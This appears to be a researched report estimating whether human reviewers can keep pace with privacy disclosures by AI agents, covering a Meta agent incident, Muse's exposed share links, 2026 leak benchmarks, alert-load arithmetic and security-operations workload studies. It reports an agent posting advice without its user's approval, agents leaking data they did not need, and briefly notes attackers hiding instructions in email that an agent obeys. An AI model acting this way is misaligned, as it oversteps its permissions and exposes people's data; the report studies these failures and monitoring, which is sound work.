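# Can Human Review Keep Up with Privacy Incidents Caused by AI Agents?

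## What an agent disclosure is and who reviews it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as mail, files, browsers or databases. An agent with access to a user's mailbox may read salaries, addresses and diagnoses, and unlike a chatbot that only answers its user, it can also write to other people. An agent disclosure is a case in which a deployed agent passes personal data to a recipient who should not have it for the purpose at hand. For example, a payroll clerk needs a colleague's salary to run the payroll, but should not receive it in an agent's summary of last week's meetings.

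People had to deal with accidental disclosures, such as letters put in the wrong envelope, long before AI agents existed. Somebody has to find the disclosure, judge how serious it is and, where the law requires, report it within a fixed time. Agents change the scale of this work because they act fast, often with nobody watching. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for what their agents do with personal information. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether organisations can effectively monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests that they may need other agents to supervise them. The regulator expects that, with people less involved, mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

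### How data reach the wrong recipient

The simplest way an agent can disclose data is in a message, by attaching the wrong file to an email or copying in the wrong person. A tool call can also disclose data without any human recipient, for instance when an agent pastes a customer's record into an outside translation service to have it translated. An agent can also create a shared link that lets anyone who has it open a page. It can store a detail during one task and bring it up in another, perhaps in front of a different person. Agents also pass information to other agents, and the ICO warns that when people cannot see this traffic, it is harder to establish where the information went. Finally, an agent can give advice that leads a person to expose the data themselves.

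How much an agent can disclose depends on how much it can read. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), wrote on 4 December that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access "on an unprecedented scale" to private data. The statement is mainly about model training and contains no count of disclosures. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages but have now promised the regulator not to. The Commission also observed that people who write to an agent's user are likely to be unaware of the agent. They can hardly report a leak from a system they don't know about, so an organisation cannot rely on them to do so.

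In an agent disclosure, the organisation's own agent passes on the data using permissions that the organisation or a user gave it, so the logs show an authorised account doing an authorised kind of thing. Break-ins that outsiders carry out with agents are a separate matter, because there an intruder takes the data and the defenders look for someone who should not be in the system at all. Some cases fall between the two, such as when an attacker hides instructions in an email and the organisation's agent obeys them. These count as agent disclosures here because the reviewer starts from the same logs, although the ICO discusses manipulated agents under security threats, separately from its remarks on oversight.

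### From action to notice

In a hypothetical case, a manager asks a company's agent to send next month's rota to a cleaning contractor. The agent finds the rota in a spreadsheet and sends the whole file, whose second tab lists forty employees' sick leave and the reasons for it.

The company scans outgoing mail for health data, and the scan raises an alert, an automated signal that a disclosure or an attack may have happened. An alert may be wrong. If the scanner reads only the first tab, it raises no alert and the disclosure is a miss, meaning a real disclosure that was never flagged, or was flagged and then wrongly closed.

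The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or escalate it for fuller investigation. In larger organisations, this is often done by the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Some teams use automated triage, in which software, often a language model with search tools, closes or escalates alerts. The person or software making the decision has to distinguish the contractor's email from similar but harmless emails. If the same file had gone to the company's occupational health service, which needed it, the alert would have been a false alert, one with no improper disclosure or successful attack behind it. It would also have been a benign trigger, because the rule correctly detected health data leaving by email but the activity was legitimate.

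In this case, the analyst escalates to an investigator, who opens the file, works out whose data it holds, asks the contractor whether anyone has read or forwarded it, and checks whether the agent sent it anywhere else. That last step depends on a record of the agent's instructions, the files it read and the tools it called.

The legal assessment usually needs other people, such as a privacy lawyer or the data protection officer, who monitors the organisation's compliance with data protection law. They assess whether the event is a personal data breach, the GDPR's term for a security failure that leads to loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of or access to personal data. (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.) They also identify the controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data are processed. The controller must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours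 of awareness, the moment when the law treats the controller as knowing of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely. In serious cases, the controller must also tell the people affected.

If an analyst closes an alert at triage, it never reaches the investigator or the lawyer. To estimate how many alerts analysts wrongly close, an organisation can draw an audit sample, in which a person re-reviews randomly chosen closed alerts.

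### Meta, March 2026: a person follows an agent's advice

In March 2026, Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, published by the technology news site The Information, described an incident at Meta based on internal communications and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reported that the answer contained inaccurate information. An employee acted on the answer, and for nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, employees without authorisation could access systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

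The accounts differ in places. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the exposure lasted over two hours, and Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, describes an engineer who asked the agent a routine question directly. Two public registers also list the case, but they add little independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* is based on a single report, and the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

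Meta confirmed the incident, said that no user data was mishandled, and told reporters that the data had not left the company. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes unauthorised access, even by a company's own employees, so where the GDPR applied, somebody would have had to establish whether any employee had looked at the data.

Neither ITPro nor Knowles reports who noticed the exposure. It set off an internal alert and ended after about two hours, so presumably someone or something at Meta caught it within that time.

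A reviewer who checked the agent's actions one by one for personal data probably would not have caught the exposure sooner. The agent's visible action was a forum post with technical advice, and none of these accounts mentions personal data in the post itself. Requiring a person to approve every post would have stopped the agent from publishing on its own, but the approver would still have had to notice that the advice was wrong, and the employee who followed it evidently did not. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." An access-rights monitor that fires when a store of user data suddenly becomes visible to a new group of employees would have had a better chance of catching the exposure.

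The case belongs in the count because the organisation faces the same investigation and legal questions, even though on a strict reading the agent passed no personal data to anybody.

### Muse, autumn 2026: links that strangers could find

Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. When a user shared a conversation, Muse created a web page that anyone with the link could open. Such services usually protect the page with a random string too long to guess. Muse's links had one, and the security firm Claroc, which examined them, thought it was long enough. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that the links were weak because Muse put the string in the hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the server, next to the conversation's title.

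Before a browser can open a page, it has to look up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS). Commercial "passive DNS" services keep searchable records of many of these lookups, mostly for studying attacks. So when the intended recipient opened a Muse link, the title and secret string in its hostname could end up in a searchable archive. Claroc searched one archive for Muse's domain, filtered out unrelated scanning traffic, and found more than 6,800 hostnames. The researchers had expected this to take real effort, but "it took one query," they wrote in a passage that Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) reproduces from Ars Technica.

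Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but the others included a small-business owner's loan application, a to-do list with part of a bank account number, and a calendar that showed when each of a company's employees would be on holiday. Claroc did not contact the people involved, so it could not tell who had meant a page to be public. The 6,800 figure is therefore a count of links that a stranger could find, and the number of agent disclosures among them is unknown. Claroc found no evidence of misuse, but it could not rule out that others had found the links first.

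Claroc, an outside firm, noticed this problem and reported it to Meta on 8 October, thirty days after the launch, then made it public on 18 October. Meta suspended sharing on 20 October after a press enquiry, according to *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026). The suspension came twelve days after the report, and a link could have been open to strangers for six weeks. A recheck that day of 40 previously open pages found that none still loaded. The titles remain in the DNS archives, where Meta cannot delete them.

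The employer whose holiday calendar was online was in a worse position than Meta. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reports that employees can sign up for Muse and connect it to their email and calendars without an administrator's approval. The employer may have no log of what the agent did, and so no alert to review. Yet it is probably the controller for its staff's data. Cornelißen notes that a public page with employees' names can be a notifiable breach under the GDPR, although Meta does not officially offer Muse in Europe. Claroc contacted none of the companies, so some may still not know that their data was exposed.

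Checking shares one at a time would have caught part of this. For example, a reviewer with a firm rule against putting staff data on pages that open without a login would have stopped the holiday calendar. But on most shares, the reviewer would have seen only an agent helping a user send a page to someone, as the user wanted. The fault was in the address design, which was the same for every link. Testing the sharing feature once with a passive DNS search would have revealed more than reading all 6,800 conversations.

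In November, Meta's reviewers had the opposite problem with the Muse agent. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) summarises internal posts seen by Reuters. One employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when the agent volunteered the balances of two bank accounts. Another conversation, about picking up a coffee table, raised suspicion that data had leaked from one user's account into another's. A member of Meta's AI staff replied that the agent appeared to be hallucinating (making things up) because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Meta confirmed that the out-of-context messages were hallucinations.

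An invented bank balance doesn't reveal anyone's real account information. People made these reports, but they create the same work as a false automated alert, because someone has to investigate before anyone can know that nothing leaked. Another report was harder to dismiss. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she was sure she had never given it access. Meta's spokesperson answered that Android users must opt in before an app can read their notifications, but a colleague had found that permission switched on by default.

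### What to measure

Whether human review can keep up depends on how many alerts arrive, how many of them people review, how many errors the reviewers make and how much time the law allows. Organisations have published few such figures for agent disclosures. Security operations centres (SOCs) have faced the same problem for years, and much of the usable evidence comes from them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 alerts arrive each day and a team reviews 300. The backlog of unreviewed alerts grows by 100 a day and reaches 1,000 after ten days. If the team works in order of arrival, a new alert then waits 1,000 ÷ 300 days, or 80 hours. During that time, nobody asks the contractor to delete the file. The delay does not by itself break the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, which starts when the organization becomes aware of the breach rather than when the alert arrives.

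Errors depend heavily on how rare real disclosures are. The base rate is the share of all agent actions, or of all alerts, that are real disclosures. Precision is the share of a monitor's alerts that are real. If 6 of the day's 300 reviewed alerts are real, precision is 2%, and reviewers should close 49 alerts for every one they escalate. Reviewing many alerts that are mostly false causes alert fatigue, a decline in reviewers' attention and accuracy. A team that wrongly closes one of the six each day misses that disclosure, in addition to any in the backlog and any that never raised an alert.

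Human review keeps up if people review alerts at least as fast as they arrive, the share of real disclosures they miss stays below a limit the organisation set in advance, and the organisation gives notice within the time the law allows after it becomes aware of a disclosure.

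## How many disclosures and alerts to expect

Before a company hires reviewers, it should estimate how many alerts will reach them. It needs to know how many actions its agents take, what share of those actions are real disclosures (the base rate), and how often its monitor flags disclosures and harmless actions. The company can count actions in its logs and measure both of the monitor's rates by running it on examples that people have already labelled. The base rate is the hardest to find. Tests that researchers published in 2026 are an obvious place to look.

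### What the 2026 tests measured

An agent asked about the weather near a user's oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, may send the hospital's name and street address to the weather service, which needs only the city. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 20 everyday requests marked with the personal details each tool needs. It tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Under an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), 81% to 88% of tool calls included at least one personal detail the tool did not need. All three models mentioned "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs" in an email asking a manager for a day off.

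An agent can only pass on data it has read. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents collect data they don't need. Its 1,182 invented cases cover 16 fields, including healthcare and finance, and an agent can complete each one using only the data the task requires. In one case, the agent needs two laboratory results and can request either those two fields or the whole patient record, which includes a home address and national identity number. The ten agents tested collected unneeded data in 7% to 52% of cases. An agent could include that data in its next message, but collecting it is not an agent disclosure until a recipient has it.

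Agents that finished more of the PrivacyPeek tasks also tended to collect more. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in conversations between two agents. Its benchmark, CIMemories Dialogue, has 4,410 dialogues in which one agent contacts another on its user's behalf, for instance to negotiate with a landlord. The seven models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. On average, they revealed about 1% to 5% of the facts they should have withheld, and those that shared more of what the task required also leaked more. Larger models didn't always leak more, since two small Qwen models leaked more than a Qwen model several times their size.

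The 1% to 5% rate is measured per fact rather than per tool call, so it isn't directly comparable to the 88%. Each invented user had about 147 personal facts. If 100 of them were off limits in a conversation, a 3% rate would mean three improper disclosures in that conversation.

A more helpful agent can also leak less. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested five models on 389 tasks in working mail, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. GPT-5.4 was the most helpful and leaked least, in 33% of tasks, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company that changes its model therefore has to measure the leak rate again, because it cannot predict whether the rate will rise or fall.

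The software around the model can affect the leak rate even more. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied groups of cooperating agents in 485 scenarios where an agent allowed to know a fact could pass it to one that wasn't. When they enlarged the groups, protected facts reached the added agents in 34% to 52% of scenarios. When they kept the model and scenarios fixed and changed only the framework (the software that coordinates the agents), the leak rate ranged from 0.3% with Google's ADK to 43% with AutoGen. Much of this sharing happens between agents inside the system, so a scanner on outgoing mail would miss it.

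### Why these are not deployment rates

The average task leak rate in AgentPrivArena is 47%. If the same share of actions in a real company were disclosures, a company whose agents took 100,000 actions a day would have 47,000 disclosures daily. That is hardly believable. The benchmark rate is high in large part because researchers write tasks in which a leak is likely, since a test with no private data would measure nothing. In *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), models leaked in 83% of responses to human users when the requests were adversarial, and in 12% in a separate check without adversarial requests. *AgentCIScope* (2026) keeps only cases that have already made another agent leak. Such tests are useful for comparing agents, but they cannot show how often leaks occur in an office agent's ordinary work, most of which is probably room bookings and status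 updates that contain nothing sensitive.

Some recent results are much lower. *AskWearables* (2026) tests agents on fitness tracker data, and three frontier models leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any condition. Twenty runs are too few to establish a base rate, though, because a model that leaks once in a thousand runs and one that leaks once in ten could easily give the same result.

These tests also count more disclosures than a privacy lawyer would, because they include any unneeded disclosure, whether or not it is unlawful. The weather service did not need the hospital's address, and sending it may conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should use no more personal data than a purpose requires. But sending it is not automatically a personal data breach that the controller must report, because the service may be a contractor with a duty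 to protect the data, or the address may not identify anyone.

A search of research preprints found no count of agent disclosures from a real deployment, although a company may have published one elsewhere. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) comes closer than most studies, with about 3,800 sessions on five commercial agents, but the researchers ran the sessions themselves with invented users. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy, as it would operate in a company.

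A company can instead estimate its own base rate by having people judge a random sample of actions from its logs. The sample has to be large. If one action in a thousand is a disclosure, a sample of 1,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of two.

### From actions to alerts

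Let *N* be the number of actions in a day and *p* the base rate, so that *Np* actions are real disclosures and *N*(1 − *p*) are harmless. The monitor flags a share *d* of the disclosures, its detection rate, and a share *f* of the harmless actions, its false-flag rate. The real alerts are then *Npd* and the false alerts *N*(1 − *p*)*f*. Adding them gives the day's load:

**alerts = *N*(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)**

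Precision is *pd* divided by (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The monitor never flags the remaining *Np*(1 − *d*) disclosures.

This example uses four assumed figures to show how the calculation works. A company's agents take 100,000 outward actions (emails, posts, shared links and calls to outside tools) a day, which could be 20 for each of 5,000 employees. Of these actions, 0.1% are disclosures. The monitor flags 90% of the disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions.

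On an average day, the company has 100 disclosures and 99,900 harmless actions. The monitor flags 90 of the disclosures and 999 of the harmless actions, so reviewers receive 1,089 alerts, and precision is 90 ÷ 1,089, or 8.3%. Reviewers have to close about 11 alerts for every one they escalate. The other 10 disclosures raise no alert, so reviewers can't find them by checking alerts.

A monitor with a 1% false-flag rate produces alerts that are 92% false because harmless actions outnumber disclosures by 999 to 1. Out of 1,000 actions, it flags about 10 harmless ones and at most one disclosure.

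The assumed detection rate of 90% may be generous. The complete detector in Ogundoyin and Ikram's protective tool, which combined pattern rules, name recognition and a language model, caught only 69% of the protected facts that the tool should have stopped. At that rate, the example company would have 31 unflagged disclosures a day instead of 10. Before tuning, the pattern and name-recognition stages found 85% of values such as names and addresses but only 36% of those that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis. The language-model stage found 39 of 40 protected facts in a small separate test. Ogundoyin and Ikram also used a language model to judge whether a message revealed a protected fact. On 299 cases labelled by people, it caught 94% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the rest, close to the example company's monitor.

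Simple rules also produce strange false alerts. The first leak detector in *AskWearables* flagged "6 h 54 min" of sleep as a resting heart rate of 54. Its precision was 67% on 159 hand-labelled results, but would be lower in a company's daily use if leaks were rarer there than in the test.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the company's other assumptions fixed.

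| Inputs | Real alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Precision | Never flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case: *p* = 0.1%, *f* = 1% | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8.3% | 10 |
| Ten times the base rate: *p* = 1% | 900 | 990 | 1,890 | 47.6% | 100 |
| A tenth of the base rate: *p* = 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Ten times the false-flag rate: *f* = 10% | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 | 0.9% | 10 |
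| A tenth of the false-flag rate: *f* = 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47.4% | 10 |

The false-flag rate affects reviewers' workload far more than the base rate of disclosures does. Ten times as many disclosures would raise the number of alerts by about three quarters, while ten times the false-flag rate would multiply it by nine. The base rate matters more for the people whose data leaks, because the number of unflagged disclosures rises in proportion to it. Precision depends mainly on the ratio between the two rates, so the second and last rows have almost the same precision despite very different workloads.

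A company whose estimate of its base rate is off by a factor of ten can still predict how many alerts to plan for fairly well, as long as it knows its false-flag rate. But it will have little idea how many disclosures it is missing.

A company can usually lower the false-flag rate by making the monitor stricter about what it flags, but the monitor will then miss more disclosures. Ogundoyin and Ikram measured this trade-off. Their judge caught 94% of leaks with a false-flag rate of 1.1% at its most lenient settings, and 62.5% with a rate of 0.4% at its strictest. In the example company, the strictest setting would reduce alerts from about 1,210 a day to about 430, but would leave about 38 disclosures unflagged instead of 6.

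Those false-flag rates come from very few errors. The labelled cases included 267 without a leak, and the judge wrongly flagged three of them at the lenient settings. Three errors in 267 are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 3%, or between 200 and 3,000 false alerts a day in the example company. Simpler rules had also failed to settle these cases, so they were probably harder than ordinary mail. Before hiring reviewers, a company should run its monitor on several thousand of its own harmless actions. The labelling time is worth spending, because a staffing plan based on the current range could be wrong by a factor of ten.

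### Lowering the load at source

The easiest preventive measure is to tell the agent to share less. In Li and Xu's test, this cut the share of tool calls with unneeded data to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar instruction on five agents, and each still collected unneeded data at more than half its original rate. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) reports a much larger drop on 120 travel, shopping and healthcare tasks, but the agents became so cautious that they completed only about 75% of the standard tasks, down from 97%.

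Trimming tool calls changes what an agent sends without changing the agent itself. Li and Xu's tool intercepts each call and deletes or blurs details that the receiving service doesn't need, such as by replacing a hospital's street address with "New York, NY". On 307 calls by three models, this cut a weighted total of unneeded details by 81% to 92%. The total gives more weight to sensitive details and to less trusted recipients, and it includes only details that the tool detected. In a separate test of 20 tasks run from start to finish, four failed, all of them map requests from which the tool had deleted the address that the user wanted directions to.

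Another approach is to check each message before the agent sends it and block it if necessary. Wang and Zhang had a second model list what the agent had read, then pass, generalise or block each piece of information in the message. Leaks fell from 46.8% of tasks to 17.8%, while average helpfulness barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.59 on a scale from 0 to 3. Some tasks still failed badly, including one where the checker generalised so much that the final message answered nothing. Language models scored all of these results, and no person had checked the scores. The remaining leaks occurred because the checker failed to list about 30% of the protected facts that the agent had read, and it could not block a fact it had not listed.

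ArguShield decides whether to send each value in an outgoing call, withhold it or ask the user to approve it. With ArguShield, the share of restricted values that agents sent without permission fell from 84% to 9% on standard tasks and from 76% to 6% on high-risk ones. Task success stayed at 97% if users approved every request and was about 93% if they approved none. Fu and Fu simulated these users. Real users may approve requests without reading them, and every question takes up someone's time. If only 2% of the example company's actions prompted a question, its employees would have to answer 2,000 questions a day, nearly twice the number of alerts its reviewers receive.

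A company can also limit where data may flow, whatever the agent decides. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a tool that considers the recipient, so that a fact can pass to an agent with permission but not to others. The share of forbidden transfers that got through fell from 96.7% to 29.25%. Their tool kept 94% of permitted transfers, whereas blanket redaction, which removes every sensitive value it detects, kept only 20.5% for about the same protection. They did not report how many tasks failed as a result. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) measured task performance for a different system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. Their system labels records by owner, and a program that the agent cannot switch off checks every attempt to write or share them. Between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked, even to recipients who were trying to extract them. The agent scored 72.4% on ordinary tasks,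 compared with 75.9% under the best competing defence.

These measures help the people whose data is at risk more than they help the reviewers. Suppose the example company installs a checker that prevents 62% of disclosures, the reduction Wang and Zhang measured. Its disclosures would fall from 100 a day to 38, and the unflagged ones from 10 to about 4. But the monitor would still flag 1% of harmless actions, so reviewers would get about 1,034 alerts a day instead of 1,089, and precision would drop from 8.3% to 3.3%. Trimming might reduce alerts more, because it leaves less personal data in each message to trigger the monitor, but none of these tests measured its effect on false alerts.

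### Counting by cause

The formula gives a daily average, which doesn't show how disclosures cluster. A base rate of 0.1% could mean 100 unrelated mistakes every day for a 30-day month, or 3,000 disclosures on one day and none on the other 29. The second pattern could occur if an administrator set new links to open for anyone and the agents shared 3,000 files before somebody noticed.

On that day, the monitor would flag about 2,700 of the links, in addition to the usual false alerts. If reviewers investigated each one separately, they would find the same cause 2,700 times. It makes more sense to count one incident, because there is one cause to find and one setting to correct. Similarly, one decision about address design exposed all of the Muse links. Ogundoyin and Ikram's test also shows that a single technical decision, the choice of framework, can cause a large share of an organisation's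 leaks.

Counting by cause also helps managers decide whether to hire more reviewers or fix a setting. The total number of disclosures alone doesn't show which is needed. It is the same for the month with the faulty setting as for the month with 100 mistakes a day, but the faulty setting needs one investigation and one correction, while the daily mistakes may need thousands.

The company still has to record every disclosure within the incident. One of the 3,000 files may be a lunch menu and another a list of diagnoses, so somebody has to work out whose data each file held and who opened it. Software can do part of this by listing the files and matching them against access logs. Reviewers should also check that the alerts in a group share a cause, or they could miss a separate disclosure that happens to involve the same tool on the same day.

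False alerts also share causes. Suppose 300 of the example company's 999 daily false alerts come from a rule that fires whenever an agent sends a payslip to the firm that runs the payroll. These are benign triggers, because the payroll firm needs the data. If reviewers only close them one at a time, the rule will produce about 300 more the next day. An exception for payslips sent to that firm would remove them all, whereas preventing every real disclosure would remove only 90 alerts a day.

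## How many alerts a team can review

Whether 1,089 alerts a day is too many depends on how many people review them and how long each alert takes. Most of the evidence on both comes from security operations centres.

### One centre over four years

The fullest measurement comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 active users and a security operations team of nine. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The monitor raised about 134,700 alerts a day until August 2020 and, with better-tuned rules, about 25,000 a day from December 2020. An automatic blocking system handled 45% of the 25,000, leaving about 13,800 a day for people.

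If all nine had spent six hours every day only on alerts, each alert would have got 14 seconds. Nobody can investigate an alert in 14 seconds, so most can't have received individual attention.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of them, or 0.01%. Failed attacks, mostly strangers scanning the network for weak points, caused 27%, and harmless activity caused 49%. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%, which may include successful attacks that nobody noticed.

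The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, which set off 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts. The single alert concerned someone using an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, and it arrived on a day with 24,920 others. The SOC caught it because of a rule it had written after an earlier case of mining. An agent that emails one wrong attachment would resemble the mining case more than the attack with 1,101 alerts.

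About 94% of the benign triggers came from three sources: security tests that the centre had ordered from outside firms, failures in the monitor's own logging, and partner organisations' websites hosted on the centre's machines. Establishing this took the researchers and two SOC analysts a lot of manual work because nobody had recorded every legitimate source of suspicious traffic. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented.

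Investigating a successful attack took 53 days on average and 253 at most, based on the 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates. These are calendar days, not hours of work. In November 2021, an intruder got in at 03:42 through a database account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, and an analyst cut off the server at 07:11. But the security operations center needed other teams' help to copy the server for forensic analysis, and didn't get the copy until 23 December.

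The three and a half hours before anyone acted fit a wider pattern. The SOC runs around the clock and attacks began at all hours, but analysts discovered most of them during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. A company whose agents work overnight should expect the same delay.

Other parts of the study apply less well to office agents. The centre runs an open network that anyone in the world can try to connect to, and the scanning this attracts has no real counterpart in an office agent's logs. The attacks the monitor missed are more relevant. It raised no useful alert for four of the eleven successful attacks in the period. In two of those four, the intruder took only a little data, such as passwords or meeting notes, and many agent disclosures are just as small.

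### Do false alerts bother analysts?

In 2019, Kokulu and colleagues published interviews with 18 security operations center (SOC) staff who complained about the volume of alerts but did not consider false positives a major problem. This surprised researchers, who had long treated false positives as the main flaw in detection tools.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts is overwhelming. One respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, but another said 50 in 200 were. The researchers then interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centers. One lead analyst said that 99% of alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them."

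When the interviewers asked what counted as a false positive, they learned that most were benign triggers. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires correctly at a company that knows its Java is outdated and has reasons to keep it. The analysts didn't regard such an alert as the tool's mistake. If Kokulu's interviewees thought the same way, they could have said that false positives were not a major problem while spending much of their day closing alerts that needed no action.

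That explanation is plausible, though Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed different people, most of them based in the UK. It also covers only how analysts describe their work, and a benign trigger takes up a reviewer's time whatever they call it.

The distinction does help in choosing a remedy. One analyst described a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off the alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A better rule would fix that. Handling benign triggers takes someone who knows the organisation. Analysts at another SOC puzzled over a surge of unfamiliar traffic until they learned it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Reviewers of agent disclosures will have the same trouble whenever a department connects its agent to a new supplier without telling them.

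### What vendors' surveys found

Most other workload figures come from surveys paid for by security vendors, which have an interest in showing that teams can't cope. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) announced a survey of 649 North American practitioners, which the Ponemon Institute ran at Crogl's expense. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) covers a survey of 250 professionals that ViB ran for Prophet Security. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) covers Vectra AI's own survey of 1,450 people. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) covers a survey of 1,150 security leaders that Vitreous World ran for Illumio.

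| Survey | Who paid | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Ponemon, 2026 | Crogl | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | Vectra AI | 2,992 on average | 63% |
| ViB, 2026 | Prophet Security | Over 50 at nearly three-quarters of organisations, over 500 at more than a quarter | 28% |
| Vitreous World, 2025 | Illumio | Over 2,000 at 67% of teams | – |

The respondents can't all have meant the same thing by "investigated". According to TechSpective, the average organisation in the Ponemon survey has seven people managing its alerts. To investigate 37% of the alerts, they would have to get through about 1,600 a day, which gives each person about a minute and a half per alert in a six-hour day. But Prophet's respondents said that an average investigation takes 75 minutes. At that pace, 1,600 alerts a day would need more than 330 people. Presumably some of Ponemon's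 respondents counted any alert that a person had glanced at or that software had grouped with others.

Illumio's survey has a similar problem. Teams reportedly spend 14.1 hours a week on false positives. At 2,000 alerts a day, even if only half are false, that is about seven seconds per false positive.

Among Prophet's respondents, 60% said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. An organisation that skips thousands of alerts needs only one such case to answer yes, so this figure doesn't show how often it happens. A more useful finding is that two in five had disabled a detection rule, or considered it, because they couldn't keep up with its alerts. Disabling a rule shrinks the backlog and raises the share of alerts investigated, but the real disclosures that the rule would have caught no longer raise an alert.

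The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has better figures on staffing. Its *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), sponsored by Elastic, reports that a security operations centre (SOC) usually has ten full-time staff and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Ten people working 40 hours a week provide 400 staff hours to cover the 168 hours in a week, so on average two or three are on duty at a time, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Some of them will be doing engineering or incident response instead of triage.

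*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), sponsored by Horizon3.ai, found that the 444 respondents most often named a lack of skilled staff as a challenge. The most common performance measure was the number of incidents handled, which 70% reported. Crowley objects that this number measures how busy a SOC is but not whether it caught the right threats. Neither edition of the survey gives alert volumes or minutes per alert. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS Institute, 2026), sponsored by TandemTrace, calculates that a hypothetical organisation with 4,500 alerts a day, at 10 minutes each, would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks.

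### Data-security alerts

Alerts about data leaving an organisation are far less common, and they more closely resemble disclosures by AI agents. Microsoft's *Data Security Index* (2024) reports that companies received an average of 66 a day, up from 52 in 2023, and that their teams reviewed 63% of the 66. Companies with more than 5,000 employees received 80 a day, and smaller ones 56. Hypothesis Group surveyed 1,376 decision-makers in August 2024 for Microsoft, which sells data-security software. The respondents were in six countries, all at companies with more than 500 employees.

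Microsoft cited the figure again the following spring, in *Mitigating insider risks in the age of AI* (Borges, 2025), to introduce an AI agent that triages alerts. The next edition of the index, *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2026), gives no new count. The best available number is therefore more than two years old, and most of the alerts it covers probably concerned people rather than agents.

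The average team in the survey reviews about 42 alerts a day and leaves 24 unreviewed. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 66 would take 16.5 hours, or three analysts with six productive hours each. The 42 already take two analysts, so one more would close the gap. If so many large companies haven't hired that analyst, either the alerts take much longer than 15 minutes or managers don't think reviewing the rest is worth the salary. At Prophet's figure of 75 minutes per alert, reviewing all 66 would take 14 analysts.

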